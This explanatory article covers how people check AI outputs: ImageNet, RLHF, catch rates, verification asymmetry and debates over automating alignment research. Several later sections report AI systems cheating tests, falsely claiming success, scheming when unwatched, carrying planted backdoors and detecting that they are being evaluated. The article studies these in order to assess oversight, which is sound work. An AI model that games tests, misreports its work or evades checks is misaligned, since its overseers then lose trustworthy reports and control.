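# Humans as verifiers: checking AI outputs instead of producing labels

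## From writing labels to checking outputs

In human verification of AI outputs, a model produces something, such as an image label, an answer, a program or a proof, and a person, the verifier, judges whether it is good enough to use. That judgment is called the verdict. Some systems use a second model, an AI verifier, instead of a person. AI systems once learned mainly from labels and examples that people wrote. People still write some, but a growing share of their work is judging what models produce.

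A training label is the answer that someone attaches to an example so that a model can learn from the pair. To label a photograph of a Burmese cat, a person has to know the breed or look it up, then type "Burmese cat". Someone checking the label sees the photograph with "Burmese cat" already beside it and answers yes or no. Checking is usually quicker, and a person who could not have named the breed may be able to do it with a reference picture.

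Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread rises. A writer explains that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. Developers call a good answer like this a demonstration, and they train the model to imitate it. A judge reads an answer that the model wrote and decides whether it is right, or which of two answers is better. If the model writes that yeast gives off oxygen, the judge needs to know enough chemistry to notice, or be willing to look it up, because the answer can be just as fluent with the mistake in it. Judging tends to be less work than writing, but how much less depends on what is being judged.

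### Earlier systems

People were correcting machine output well before deep learning. Around 1990, the Penn Treebank project at the University of Pennsylvania set out to tag several million words of American English by part of speech. It used suggested labels, which a model proposes and a person reviews and corrects. *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990) compared this method with tagging from scratch. Four annotators tagged four texts by hand, then corrected the program's tags on four others. Correcting took about 20 minutes per 1,000 words, against about 40 for tagging by hand. The corrected texts differed from a benchmark version on 4.0% of words, and the hand-tagged texts on 5.4%. The comparison somewhat favours correcting, because the annotators had trained on it for fifteen hours, against six for tagging, and always did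 it second. The checking was also far from complete, since it only about halved the program's original disagreement with the benchmark, which was 7.8% of words.

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) used checking on a much larger scale to build a huge collection of labelled photographs. They searched several image search engines for each category and gathered over 10,000 pictures on average. Only about a tenth of such search results show the right thing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a batch of these pictures with a definition of the category and checked whether each one contained the object, so they didn't have to think of its name.

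The workers sometimes disagreed, and six chosen at random split three to three on whether one picture showed a Burmese cat. Deng and colleagues therefore collected several votes per picture, with more for the harder categories. Two yes votes with none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. A separate group of people inspected the accepted pictures in 80 categories and found that 99.7% were correct on average.

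ImageNet eventually reached 14,197,122 images, according to the survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), which found that most large image-classification datasets were built with the same propose-then-verify method. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network on ImageNet labels, which people had produced by answering yes-or-no questions. In 2012 the network won the yearly ImageNet competition by a wide margin, one of deep learning's best-known successes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, credits this result with making the competition famous in industry and academia.

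Yes-or-no questions cannot supply everything a model needs, though. A system that locates objects learns from bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people draw tightly around each object. *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* (Su, Deng and Fei-Fei, 2012) divided this work into three small tasks. One worker drew a single box, a second judged whether it was good, and a third checked whether any object in the picture still lacked one. Drawing a box took a median of 25.5 seconds, judging it 9.0 seconds and checking for missing boxes 7.8 seconds. Having a second person check a box therefore took about a third as long as having them draw it again. The time saved was smaller than this suggests, because each rejected box had to be redrawn and the verifiers accepted only 4,267 of 6,861 boxes (62.2%). The verifiers were checking boxes drawn by people, but their job was otherwise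 much like checking a model's output today.

### Judging answers to train a model

Some behaviour is easier to judge than to demonstrate. It isn't clear how a person would demonstrate a backflip to a simulated robot whose body is quite unlike a human's, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of one-to-two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach new behaviours, including the backflip.

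This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form for language models, the model writes several answers to the same request and people compare them. Developers then train a second model to predict those judgments. The language model writes many more answers, the second model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle can then repeat, with people comparing the improved model's answers.

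The second model, the reward model, takes a request and an answer and returns a score. It is trained to give a higher score to the answer that people preferred than to the one they passed over. Developers need it because training requires far more scores than people could provide. The score predicts whether a particular group of verifiers would approve of the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is correct. If those verifiers regularly miss some kind of error, the reward model cannot learn from their verdicts that it is an error.

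OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model designed to follow instructions, on both written demonstrations and human judgments of model answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the work, which used about 40 contractors, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The training data included demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and rankings for some 33,000, so judging already covered more prompts than writing, although the demonstrations were used first and gave the later training its starting point. For each ranking, a contractor put between four and nine of the model's answers in order. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

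### The verifier's job today

Checking was part of the work from early on, but models now produce most of what people check, and the outputs have grown from single tags to whole programs and pieces of research. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *DALL*, a paper on a text-labelling system, that the human role "increasingly focuses on validating or correcting" labels from language models. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a typical division of labour in which a language model labels the data, a verifier (often itself a model) scores the labels, and people redo a selected subset.

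The subset selected for human checking can be small. For *iWorld-Bench* (2026), a test of models that simulate interactive environments, a model labelled 330,000 video clips and three AI verifiers judged each label. The verifiers disagreed on 61,380 clips (18.6%), and people accepted or corrected the labels on those. Other projects still have people check everything. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), language models proposed topic tags for 257 research papers, and reviewers compared every tag with the text of the paper and looked for tags the models had missed.

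In software, much of the work has shifted from writing code to checking it. Anthropic's model Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's securities filing. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 57% of organisations required a person to review all AI-generated code. Research is shifting in the same direction. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

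An AI company is an extreme case, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the shift from producing to evaluating describes where experiments and early adopters are heading, not the labour market as a whole. Writing labels also still has value. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried three ways for experts to improve the written rules that language models use to label transcripts of tutoring sessions. Experts reviewed and edited rule changes proposed by a model, answered questions about unclear rules, or labelled difficult cases themselves and explained their labels. The third method produced the best rules, and models using them matched expert labels 64.9% of the time. At least in this project, experts contributed more by making their own judgments than by editing a model's draft.

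### What a verdict looks like and where it goes

Verdicts come in several forms, and each leaves something open.

| Form of verdict | What the verifier returns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Yes or no to a single output | What the right answer would have been, after a rejection |
| Comparison | The better of two outputs, or a ranking of several | Whether even the best one is correct |
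| Score | A number on a scale, such as 1 to 7 for quality | Which part of the output gained or lost the points |
| Correction | A repaired version of the output | Whether the verifier examined the parts left unchanged |
| Approval of an action | Permission or refusal before an AI agent acts | Whether the action will have the effect the verifier expects |

The last form of checking applies to agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending messages, running programs or moving money. Ready Thoughts' *The human review step is not optional* (2026) recounts a demonstration at a Cisco conference in which a customer-service agent tried to refund $1,200 to someone who had paid $700. Monitoring software held the payment until a person could decide. A vendor staged this example, so it isn't evidence of how often such checks succeed, but it does show that the person decides before the money moves.

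Developers use verdicts in four places. One is training data, where verdicts decide which examples a model learns from. For the robot demonstrations in *HiFi-UMI* (2026), people confirm or correct AI-written labels and mark bad samples for removal, concentrating on those that automatic checks have flagged. Verdicts also supply the reward in RLHF. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the technical document published with the model) lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the work of its crowd workers.

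Verdicts are also used for evaluation, where they measure a model without changing it. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors score answers from 1 to 7 and tick yes-or-no boxes for faults such as invented facts. People also evaluate agents, and they don't always agree on what counts as success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), two annotators judged whether an agent had achieved the right outcome on 106 computer tasks and disagreed on 22. The remaining use is controlling agents already in service, as in the refund example.

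The damage from a missed error depends on how the output is used. In training data, the error becomes one wrong example among many, while in RLHF it leads to the model being rewarded for the mistake. In an evaluation, it makes the model look better than it is. If a deployed agent makes the error, the customer receives the extra $500.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can pass a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or flag a correct one, which is a false alarm. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags.

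Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers, and 20 are wrong. The verifier flags 15 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the five wrong answers the verifier missed are false acceptances. The false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

Neither rate means much without the other. A verifier who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every correct output. Su and colleagues found that some workers rated every box as good, or every box as bad, without looking. They therefore planted boxes of known quality in each batch, some good and some deliberately spoiled, and accepted a worker's verdicts only if the worker did well on those. The spoiled boxes are an early case of seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the outputs to measure the catch rate.

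Published accuracy figures often report the share of accepted answers that are correct instead of either of these rates. In the example above, 77 answers pass and 72 of them are correct, so about 94% of the accepted answers are right even though the verifier missed a quarter of the errors. ImageNet's 99.7% is the same kind of figure. It covers only the pictures that the workers kept and doesn't show how many good ones they rejected.

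## Choosing tasks that a human can check

Much of the case for human verifiers rests on the claim that checking an answer takes less work than producing one. The saving is very large for some tasks and slight for others, and a few tasks are harder to check than to do. It is useful to find out which kind a task is before setting up a check, because collecting more verdicts does not help if the verifiers cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

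### Problems with a quick check

The claim is clearest in mathematics. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 8,633. You can find them by dividing by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), which gives the answer on the 24th try, at 89. Checking a proposed answer of 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows as the numbers get larger. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that finding such a solution can be practically impossible even though confirming it takes a split second, and that internet security depends on this difference.

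Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Formally, a checking procedure V takes a question x and a proposed certificate w. If the answer to x is yes, V accepts at least one w, and if the answer is no, V accepts none. The length of w and the running time of V may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. For the question "does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 100?", 89 is a certificate, and V can check it with one division.

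Another class, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains questions outside P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

With a check this good, the producer doesn't have to be reliable. Cook applies this point to AI. Suppose a person needs an hour to write an answer, a model gets it right one time in six, and each check takes five minutes. Finding a right answer then takes six checks on average, or half an hour, which is half the time the person needs to write one.

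But this calculation only works if the check is nearly perfect. Suppose the verifier catches 75% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If the same model gives 24 answers, of which 4 are right and 20 are wrong, the verifier accepts the 4 right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. Multiplying two proposed factors, such as 89 and 97, catches every wrong factorization, but a person checking essays by reading them will miss some of the bad ones.

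### Where the comparison breaks down

NP is poor evidence that checking is easy in general, because the class by definition includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

Many tasks that are hard to check require showing that something has no flaws. A reviewer can prove that a program has a bug with one failing input, which anyone can rerun, but proving that it has no bugs means ruling out failure on every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. Reviewers therefore read the code and reason about it, and sometimes a formal proof can cover every input, but both take much more skill than rerunning one failure. Similarly, a reviewer can reject a plan after finding one impossible step, but has to think through everything that could go wrong before approving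 it.

Sometimes no general check exists. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and quits, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. In practice, a verifier can work around this by accepting only programs that obviously stop and sending the rest back for simplification. That policy fails against a programmer who deliberately writes a program that looks certain to stop but doesn't.

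The discussion under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) raises a different difficulty, using the example of choosing a refrigerator. The buyer wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values, but cannot write down a test that only that refrigerator would pass. Even a supposed proof that one refrigerator is best would not help much, because the buyer could not tell whether its assumptions about their values were correct.

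Another commenter replied that this isn't a matter of complexity classes. The refrigerator buyer lacks a specification, a statement of what counts as correct, and a faster computer would not supply one. For a hard computational problem, people can usually describe a method that would work given enough time, such as trying every possibility. They can't describe even a slow method for choosing a refrigerator. If they could write down a formula that scored refrigerators correctly, choosing one would be easy, since a shop stocks few enough to score them all.

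A task can be hard to check because the goal is unclear, or because the goal is clear but it's hard to tell whether anyone has met it. The refrigerator is hard to check for the first reason, and the bug-free program for the second. More testing time helps with the program but does little for the refrigerator. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring AI abilities, makes the same distinction and argues that existing tests contain too few tasks of either kind compared with real software work.

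### The case for checking

In 2022 Jan Leike was working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike wanted AI systems to produce much of the alignment research while people judged the results. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues at length that evaluation is easier than generation across many fields, so people would make faster progress by judging alignment research than by doing all of it themselves.

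Most of the evidence that checking work is easier than doing it comes from ordinary life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less effort judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and they still learn at least something about its quality. Where buyers can't judge a product, the market tends to fill with bad ones. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on their labels. Customers would need laboratory equipment to find this out, so most never do.

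The most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had two committees judge the same papers independently. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, and four three-hour reviews take 12 hours. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept papers rated highly enough for a talk.

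NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on 62.5% of papers (both accepting 1/16 and both rejecting 9/16). At 77% agreement, two committees disagree on 23 papers in every 100. If each accepts 25, each would reject 11 or 12 of the other's choices, nearly half. The reviews clearly carry information, especially about the best papers, but they are noisy for the rest. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers with the same blind spot will miss the same flaw.

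Leike also argues that alignment would be in trouble without this principle even if people did all the research. A person who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it, because nobody else could tell whether it was good. This is a fair point against anyone who trusts human researchers but distrusts all checking, though it doesn't show that people can check well enough.

Leike also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data contains one. Another is an AI system that predicts well how a drug will affect the body but can't explain its predictions. People could not tell whether its new drug was safe without running trials, and even trials might miss side effects that take years to appear.

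The exception that matters most for AI is deliberate deception. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, by controlling only the random numbers used in training a model. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would read the training code and find nothing wrong. If the code might be dangerous, the reviewer also can't just run it to see what happens. Leike accepts that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

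In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) repeats his claim that evaluation is easier than generation and strengthens it, saying it holds "in particular for alignment research". In the same talk, he acknowledges that researchers often have no ground truth for what good alignment research is. Without it, they cannot directly measure how often their judgments are right.

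### What makes a task easy to verify

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, asks which tasks are easier to check than to do. Sudoku puzzles are slow to solve but quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

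Wei gives five conditions under which a task is easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, as well as pass or fail them.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the more verifiable a task is in this sense, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A developer can have the model make a huge number of attempts and learn from the score on each. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gives a similar list in a post quoted by Willison (2025): the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each.

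The supporting evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they meet the first four conditions. Since there are few popular benchmarks that don't meet them to compare against, we can't tell from the track record how much verifiability matters.

People rarely meet these conditions, which describe an ideal check for training. A person needs hours to read a long report, gets tired and can read only one at a time. The yes-or-no questions used to build ImageNet came fairly close to the ideal, because each took little time and many workers could answer at once.

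Preparation can also make a task easier to check. With an answer key, a grader can mark a competition problem without solving it, and good tests can check a program much faster than a person can read it. Someone still has to write the key or the tests, and any mistakes or gaps in them weaken the check. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although building it takes a team of engineers many years. That check is incomplete, because a layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

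### The case against, and the replies

Wentworth thinks hidden faults like this are typical. The essay traces most of the differences between Wentworth's views and those of Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who led the backflip work, to one belief. As Wentworth reads him, Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, so people can safely delegate most kinds of work, including alignment research.

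Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary household objects such as a keyboard, a chair, a water bottle and a refrigerator. Wentworth claims that if you research one of them at random in depth, you will usually find that it is bad in some way the owner hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. In the comments, Wentworth gives the example of a desk and screen that hold the neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, feels sore hours later and doesn't connect the two. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. AI systems doing alignment research would have the same weak incentive, and their work would be bad in ways that people don't know to look for.

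Several readers who shared Christiano's outlook replied that Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue was that checking is easier than producing. A buyer may fail to notice that a chair will hurt their neck, but building a better chair would be much harder than noticing. One commenter added that people constantly depend on things others have made, and get far more done than they could by making everything themselves. Another thought the essay didn't describe Christiano's view accurately at all.

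A verifier can get help finding flaws. Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it, so Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, suggests having another model point out possible bugs. The verifier can then check each one instead of searching the whole program. If the model reports no bugs, though, the verifier still has to decide whether to believe that nothing is wrong.

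Wentworth replied that even if many properties are easy to check, a single one that people can't check can block delegation if their survival depends on that property. Whether an AI system is secretly deceiving its developers could be such a property.

Both sides accept that some important properties are hard to verify and that people can usually judge a chair more easily than build one. They disagree about how useful an imperfect check is. Christiano's defenders think a reasonable chance of catching each fault is valuable, because it lets people send bad work back and gives the producer a reason to do better. A commenter on the essay quotes the opposing view that evaluation offers no advantage "until you get basically perfect at it". Any fault the verifier cannot see stays in the work, and a producer under pressure to pass will end up with more faults of that kind.

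Experience favours Christiano's side for ordinary work. Companies hire contractors they can't fully assess, accept some bad results and still benefit overall. But that depends on being able to discover a mistake later and recover from it, as the buyer of an uncomfortable chair can by getting another one. Wentworth's argument is much stronger for dangerous AI systems, because their developers may not get a second try. When a commenter asked for more examples that could settle the matter, Wentworth agreed that the dispute was testable but said testing it would take a lot of work, since someone would have to research many different products in depth.

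### Judging research

The dispute matters most in practice for research, because AI systems now do a growing share of it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers which parts of alignment research people could trust AI systems to do. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes two ways of evaluating a piece of work. Someone given a new string theory textbook could examine what it says (output-focused evaluation) or look into who wrote it and how (process-focused evaluation). Most real judgments combine the two.

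Researchers get much of their process evidence about a human colleague without extra effort. They usually have good reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get the right answer and not just to impress. People have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on checking its output. To get more process evidence, researchers can study how a system's behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, or examine its internal workings. Both methods become less reliable if the system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own and may behave well only when it expects someone to be watching.

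How far output-focused evaluation can go depends on the field. Carlsmith describes three broad kinds of work. In the first, a single number measures progress, such as how well a model predicts text. The second is ordinary science, which has no such number, so scientists have to argue about whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They can settle many of those arguments with further experiments or mathematics, and they generally have a good record of doing so. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people mostly have to think and argue, and disagreements can last for centuries.

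Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because experiments could test its predictions. Much alignment research can also be checked like ordinary science, but developing an overall safety strategy or identifying new ways that an AI system could become dangerous often can't.

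Experiments don't remove the need for judgment. Suppose a biologist wants to know how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal, and times how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between them. The result could be repeatable and still be wrong if most of the chemical had drifted away instead of being reabsorbed. Once someone suggests this, another experiment can test it. But it is hard to know whether a study has missed something that nobody has suggested yet, just as it is hard to know whether a program with no known bugs has undiscovered ones.

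Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, and proposes starting with research that experiments can check. AI systems could do large amounts of this research, including experiments on how well different evaluation methods work, and people could then use the best methods on conceptual research. The plan depends on methods that work on testable questions also working on untestable ones, which nobody can confirm directly.

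### When the errors are connected

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) challenge that step in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. That research informs an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next system is not scheming. They argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI system tried to sabotage it.

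Their argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can do some fuzzy tasks well. They recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, without being able to define exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment on them is reliably wrong in some direction. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed, without evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 corrected them. Physicists could wait for the correction, but a developer who wrongly declares a dangerous AI system safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

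Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an AI system might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test detect that it is being tested, and a reviewer might not think to look for this. AI systems can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and might eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow.

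The paper gives direct evidence for only part of this. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will produce misleading work under pressure, but not that reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

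Their most original point is about correct research. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that a new system is not scheming. The chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper is twice as likely to get its result if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers depend on the same theory of why models behave as they do. After reading them, a reviewer still gives a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case none of the papers is evidence of anything. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. (These numbers are illustrative; Bowkis and colleagues give the example without any.) A verifier could correctly find nothing wrong with any of the ten papers and still draw a badly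 mistaken conclusion from the set.

AI systems that come from the same training are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do, including ones that nobody has identified. One response is to have an AI system choose a few key papers for people to study closely, but then people have to trust its choice. Another is to divide the assessment into smaller questions that may be easier to judge. Some of those questions will also be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, and someone still has to combine the answers while accounting for the connections between them.

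Carlsmith's earlier essay gives a partial answer. At first, people would be judging AI research at the level of the best human experts, and people already judge one another's work at that level. Companies in every science also have a financial incentive to find better ways to evaluate AI work. But Carlsmith accepts that combining many pieces of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is itself partly conceptual work. This leaves open whether people can make those last judgments well when they have only a few to make. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on finished research projects whose results are already known, and on tasks that experts can judge and beginners can't.

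### Five questions to ask about a task

Someone deciding whether to rely on a human check can first ask whether there is a ground truth, a fact that would settle whether the output is right, and where that fact lies. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, distinguishes properties whose ground truth is human judgment, which are easy to verify, from those whose ground truth is out in the world, which are hard to verify. For example, a few readers can establish whether an advertisement for a supplement is clear, but not whether the supplement works. If there is no ground truth and informed people would go on disagreeing, the verdict is only the verifier's opinion and should be treated as such.

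An output is also easier to check when a verifier can locate its errors. An invented quotation is in a particular sentence, and anyone with the source can confirm that it is false. A missing argument is harder to find because there is no particular sentence to check. The producer can often help by giving a source for each claim or showing each step of a calculation, so that the verifier has specific things to check.

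The choice also depends on how much expertise and time the check takes compared with doing the task from scratch. If checking a data-processing script takes as long as writing one, a person who needs to be sure might as well write it. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* recommends separating tasks that are merely expensive to verify from other hard ones, and expects AI to take over the expensive ones much sooner. An organisation can pay for a laboratory test, but it may not be able to settle a philosophical dispute at any price.

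Outputs are also harder to check when their consequences appear only later. A commenter under Wentworth's essay lists inventions that seemed promising until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, and notes that the problems sometimes took decades to emerge. Even a careful verifier can't see the most important evidence on the day such an output arrives.

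Finally, the choice of task depends on whether the producer gains from misleading the verifier. A contractor might, if payment depends on approval. The same problem can arise with a model that has no intent to mislead, because training on verdicts rewards whatever the verifier approves. Catch rates measured on honest mistakes may then overstate how well the check works, since the errors that remain are the ones the verifier misses.

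The table applies the five questions to four tasks.

| Task | Ground truth | Locating an error | Expertise and time | Delayed consequences | Gain from misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the breed of a cat in a photograph | The cat's actual breed | Easy, with only one label to check | A reference picture and a few seconds | None | Little |
| Writing a program | Whether it does what its users need | Easy for a failure that someone can reproduce, hard for the rest | A programmer, for minutes or days | Some bugs surface months later | Some, if training rewards approval |
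| Recommending a diet | Its effect on people's health | Hard, because many other things affect health | A trial lasting years | Yes | High for anyone selling the diet |
| Assessing whether a new AI system is safe | How the system behaves once in use | Hard, because an error may lie in how the evidence fits together | Leading experts, who may still disagree | Yes, and possibly irreversible | High, if training rewards approval |

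A bad answer to one question doesn't always rule out a human check. If the check needs expertise, the organisation can hire an expert. If errors are hard to locate, it can ask for the output in a different form, and if consequences come late, it can start with a small trial it can undo. The problem is much harder to fix when the consequences are late and irreversible and the producer gains from misleading the verifier. In that case, a verifier's approval is weak grounds for going ahead.

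## Checking labels that a model has proposed

Labels on pictures are among the easiest model outputs to check, and developers have built a production procedure around checking them. It usually runs as a cycle:

1. A model proposes labels for a batch of examples.
2. Verifiers accept or reject each suggested label.
3. People correct the rejected labels, or label those examples from scratch.
4. Developers retrain the model on the accepted and corrected labels.
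5. The retrained model proposes labels for the next batch.

In this cycle the model learns from people's corrections, unlike the search engines that found ImageNet's candidate pictures, which did not learn from the workers' votes. The model's suggestions should therefore improve from one round to the next and leave people less to fix.

### Training a detector on yes and no

Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) gave an early full demonstration in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, where they trained a program to locate objects in photographs without anyone drawing a box. They started with 3,550 photographs whose labels named the objects but didn't give their positions. A rough detector trained on those labels placed its box correctly in 43% of the photographs. Five people then checked its boxes one at a time, pressing 1 for yes or 0 for no.

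A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered together. For example, a box that contained a whole dog and an equal area of background would just pass.

When people accepted a box, it became an example for retraining the detector, and its photograph left the pool. When they rejected one, the program removed it from the long list of candidate boxes that the detector chose from in that photograph, along with every other candidate that overlapped it by half or more. This could not remove the perfect box, because a wrong box overlaps the perfect one by less than half. The retrained detector then scored the remaining candidates, and people judged the one with the highest score.

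To see how much each use of the verdicts contributed, Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated verifiers who never made mistakes. Retraining on accepted boxes alone raised the share of correctly located objects from 43% to 82%, after an average of four checks per photograph. When the program also narrowed its search, it reached 82% after at most two checks per photograph and eventually reached 95%.

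The real verifiers took 1.6 seconds per verdict and 5.8 hours in total. Based on timings published by Su and colleagues, drawing the boxes would have taken 33 hours at 26 seconds each, or 53 hours at 42 seconds each with quality control. The detector trained on verified boxes scored 45% on mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of how accurately a detector finds objects. The same detector trained on drawn boxes scored 51%. In 5.8 hours, people could have drawn boxes for only some of the photographs, and a detector trained on those boxes would have scored 30% to 33%.

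Asking for more detailed verdicts did not save time overall. In another version, verifiers who rejected a box also had to say what was wrong with it, for example that it contained only part of the object. This narrowed the search faster, but each verdict took 2.4 seconds, and reaching the same 45% took 7.7 hours.

Of the verdicts, 14.8% of the yes judgments and 8.5% of the no judgments were wrong. A wrong yes put a bad box into the training data, and nobody looked at that photograph again, while a wrong no led the program to remove the object's true location from the search. Most of the mistakes concerned borderline boxes, and 48% involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture. The final detector was still about as accurate as one trained on the simulated perfect verdicts, because a box that almost fits is a usable example.

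### When checking first saves time

Let v be the time it takes to check a suggestion, m the time it takes to label an item from scratch, and p the share of suggestions that are correct. Someone who ignores the suggestions spends m on every item. Someone who checks first spends v on every item, and then another m on the share 1 − p that turn out to be wrong. Checking first saves time when

v + (1 − p)m < m,

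which simplifies to p > v/m. If checking takes a tenth as long as labelling, the model has to be right more than a tenth of the time.

Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) derived this rule in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation* and extended it to several suggested boxes for the same picture. The quickest strategy is to show the boxes from most to least likely to be accepted, stop when the next box's chance of acceptance falls to v/m, and then ask the person to draw one.

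The rule shows why the 2016 saving was so large. If drawing a box takes 25.5 seconds and checking one takes 1.8, as Konyushkova and colleagues assume, suggestions are worth checking even if only 7% of them are right. But drawing soon became much faster. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) describes a method in which people click on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of the object, instead of placing the corners of a box in empty space. This took 7 seconds per box, compared with 34.5 for traditional drawing of the same quality. At that speed, more than 26% of suggestions must be right for checking to save time, and the 33 hours of drawing in the earlier comparison would shrink to about 9.

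Konyushkova and colleagues simulated both situations with fast drawing and a strict standard for the boxes. With a weak detector, checking one box before drawing took 7.62 seconds on average, compared with 7.00 seconds for drawing straight away. With a strong detector, it took 3.45 seconds. By the formula, these times mean that the simulated person accepted about 17% of the weak detector's boxes and 76% of the strong detector's, below and above the 26% threshold. When the detector was retrained over several rounds, their system used drawing almost every time at first and moved towards checking as the detector's boxes improved.

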